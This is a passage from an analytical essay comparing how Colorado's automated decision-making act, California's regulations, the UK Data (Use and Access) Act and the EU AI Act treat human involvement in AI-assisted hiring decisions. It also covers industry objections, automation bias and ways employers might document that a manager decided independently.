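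The act, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes routine scheduling, spreadsheets that need manual analysis and don't use machine learning, and systems that only summarise, organise or present information for human review. The last exclusion doesn't cover a system that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference with a material influence. A firm that replaced its ranked list with plain summaries in random order would therefore have a good argument that the act doesn't apply. But a summary that describes one applicant as a natural leader contains an inference, and it may influence the manager as much as a score would.

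### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. Staney reports that if the law covers the tool, a rejected applicant must receive a notice within 30 days explaining the tool's role. The employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, in which AI "may not assist," the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

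The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which the department later revised, shows what such a notice might contain. In one example, an employer tells a candidate that an automated score counted equally with its interviewers' scores. In another, software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer must notify the other 77. The draft also says that an employer fails to comply if it can't explain how the output influenced the decision. A firm whose language model ranks people without giving reliable reasons would have trouble meeting this requirement.

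The right to human review applies only as far as it is commercially reasonable, but reviews could still take a lot of work. If 20 of the 199 unsuccessful applicants ask for a review and each takes half an hour, the firm needs ten hours of a trained person's time, without help from the model. For a single vacancy, this is much less work than reading all 200 applications beforehand, so a firm might prefer to accept that the law covers its tool, send the notices and review the cases people complain about. The drawback is that somebody else may have the job by the time a case is reviewed.

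The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state can't yet enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's earlier AI law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that in April a federal magistrate judge protected companies from penalties and investigation for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The legislature replaced the law in May, but Staney reports that on 3 December 2026 the freeze was still in place and the adopted rules were not yet final. After the freeze ends, only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

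### The dispute over ordinary tools

Business groups object that the presumption covers tools that don't decide anything. The US Chamber of Commerce made the most developed case against it in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted on 26 October, the day of the public hearing, in response to that month's draft. The Chamber argued that applying the presumption whenever the software's output is consistent with the outcome confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often with more accurate software.

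Crenshaw is right that two refund departments can agree with their model equally often although only one of them follows it. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence about who decided, and the employer is the only party that can. A rejected applicant can't know whether the manager opened her file. The adopted wording also weakens Crenshaw's objection, because agreement with the software no longer seems to trigger the presumption. However, the presumption now applies to more decisions, including those where the manager saw the score and ignored it.

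Crenshaw also warned that the rule would remove the incentive to conduct human review. This is less convincing, since a documented review is the main way to rebut the presumption. But an employer may well decide that the paperwork isn't worth it, and Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

Three other requests concern particular kinds of tool:

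- SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted the rules to exempt software that sorts applications or transactions for human review. This is reasonable if a person eventually reviews every case and the software only arranges the queue. If the cases at the bottom never reach anybody, the sorting decides them.
- Crenshaw wanted to exclude "if-then" rules and cut-offs that people set beforehand. A rule that every driver must hold a licence is a human decision that software carries out. A rule that rejects everyone with a score below 70 is different, because a person chose the number but a model produced the score.
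- CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, worried about forecasting tools, such as one that predicts a need for 40 workers on a shift. The act's definition of material influence includes "constraining" a decision, and such a forecast limits how many people get work. But the presumption requires an output about a person, so a clarification would probably do little harm.

Other business groups told the attorney general that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after publication.

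Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. The privacy organisation EPIC filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and one of its lawyers testified at the hearing. The evidence on human approvers partly supports the groups' position. People who see a recommendation often follow it without realising, so a rule that took an employer's word for its manager's independence would miss many cases where the recommendation influenced the manager. The adopted rule also has a weakness for applicants, because an employer that rebuts the presumption may owe them no notice, leaving them little chance to dispute its account of the review.

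### Human involvement in California and the UK

California's regulations apply to fewer employers and fewer tools. A company must be covered by the state's privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that law covers businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The company's software must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning the company uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

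Zweifel-Keegan explains that human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it alongside other relevant information, and be able to settle or overturn the decision on that basis. These resemble the points an employer can use to rebut Colorado's presumption, but in California they determine whether the software counts as automated decision-making technology. If a manager knows what the scores mean, reads the ten files and can hire anyone on the list, the regulations don't cover those ten decisions, though they still cover the 190 rejections if the company is large enough.

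Those applicants may still get less protection than they would in Colorado. California generally requires a company to let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used solely to assess someone's ability to do a job, if the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. A hiring model that only scores skills might qualify for this exception.

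The UK now uses a similar idea with less detail. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but lets the government do so in regulations.

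The UK also made automated decisions easier to justify. The firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions in the old Article 22 to make a significant decision automatically, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The firm could therefore reject the 190 applicants automatically, as long as it provides these safeguards. It would need more care with the shortlist. If the manager simply confirms the first name, the choice rests almost entirely on profiling, and clicking to send the offer is unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement.

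### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is generally high-risk, and Article 14 requires its developer to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

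These duties apply even if the manager makes every decision alone after reading all 200 files. The act does exempt some systems in its high-risk categories that don't materially influence decisions, but not systems that profile people. A model that ranks applicants by their personal data therefore isn't exempt.

Article 14 is unusual in recognising that a person with full authority may still defer to a machine. But being aware of a bias doesn't eliminate it. In the search experiment by Epstein and colleagues, a warning about biased rankings reduced the rankings' effect by less than half. A developer could add such a warning, train the managers and still leave the model in control of most decisions. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure it.

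The act originally applied these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An employer should check the amended text before relying on either date.

### Influence and procedure

SCHUFA and the Colorado act both test for influence: SCHUFA asks whether a lender draws strongly on a score, and the Colorado act whether an output affects the outcome. California's three conditions concern procedure, since a reviewer can meet all of them and still choose whatever the model ranks first. The UK's test could concern either influence or procedure, depending on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful". Article 14 mostly concerns whether a person can intervene, not whether they do.

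In practice, even the tests of influence rely largely on evidence of procedure. Colorado's list covers what the manager read, how long they had, and whether they had the authority and expertise to disagree. The 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial had most of these advantages, and the agent's preference still determined most of their choices. An employer that documented the same advantages might persuade a regulator that its manager decided independently. Conversely, a manager who ignores the scores but keeps no notes could fail to rebut the presumption.

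The law has good reason to look at procedure, because a court has to decide what happened to one applicant. A flip rate describes a large group and can't show which decisions the model settled, so it is better evidence about an employer's whole process than about a single rejection.

The most useful record for a single case is a choice the manager writes down before seeing the model's output. The manager reads the ten files without scores, notes a first choice and the reason for it, and only then opens the ranking. If the final choice is the same, the note is strong evidence that the score didn't change it. If the final choice is different, the model probably influenced it, and the firm can prepare the notice. This record covers only the ten people whose files the manager receives, so the firm would still have to treat the other 190 as rejected by the model.

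Such records can also hurt the firm that keeps them. If they show that managers abandon their first choice whenever the model disagrees, a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use them as evidence. A cautious legal department might prefer a signed checklist, which meets many of the procedural requirements without recording how the model influenced the manager. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving employers credit for testing their managers and correcting the problems they find.
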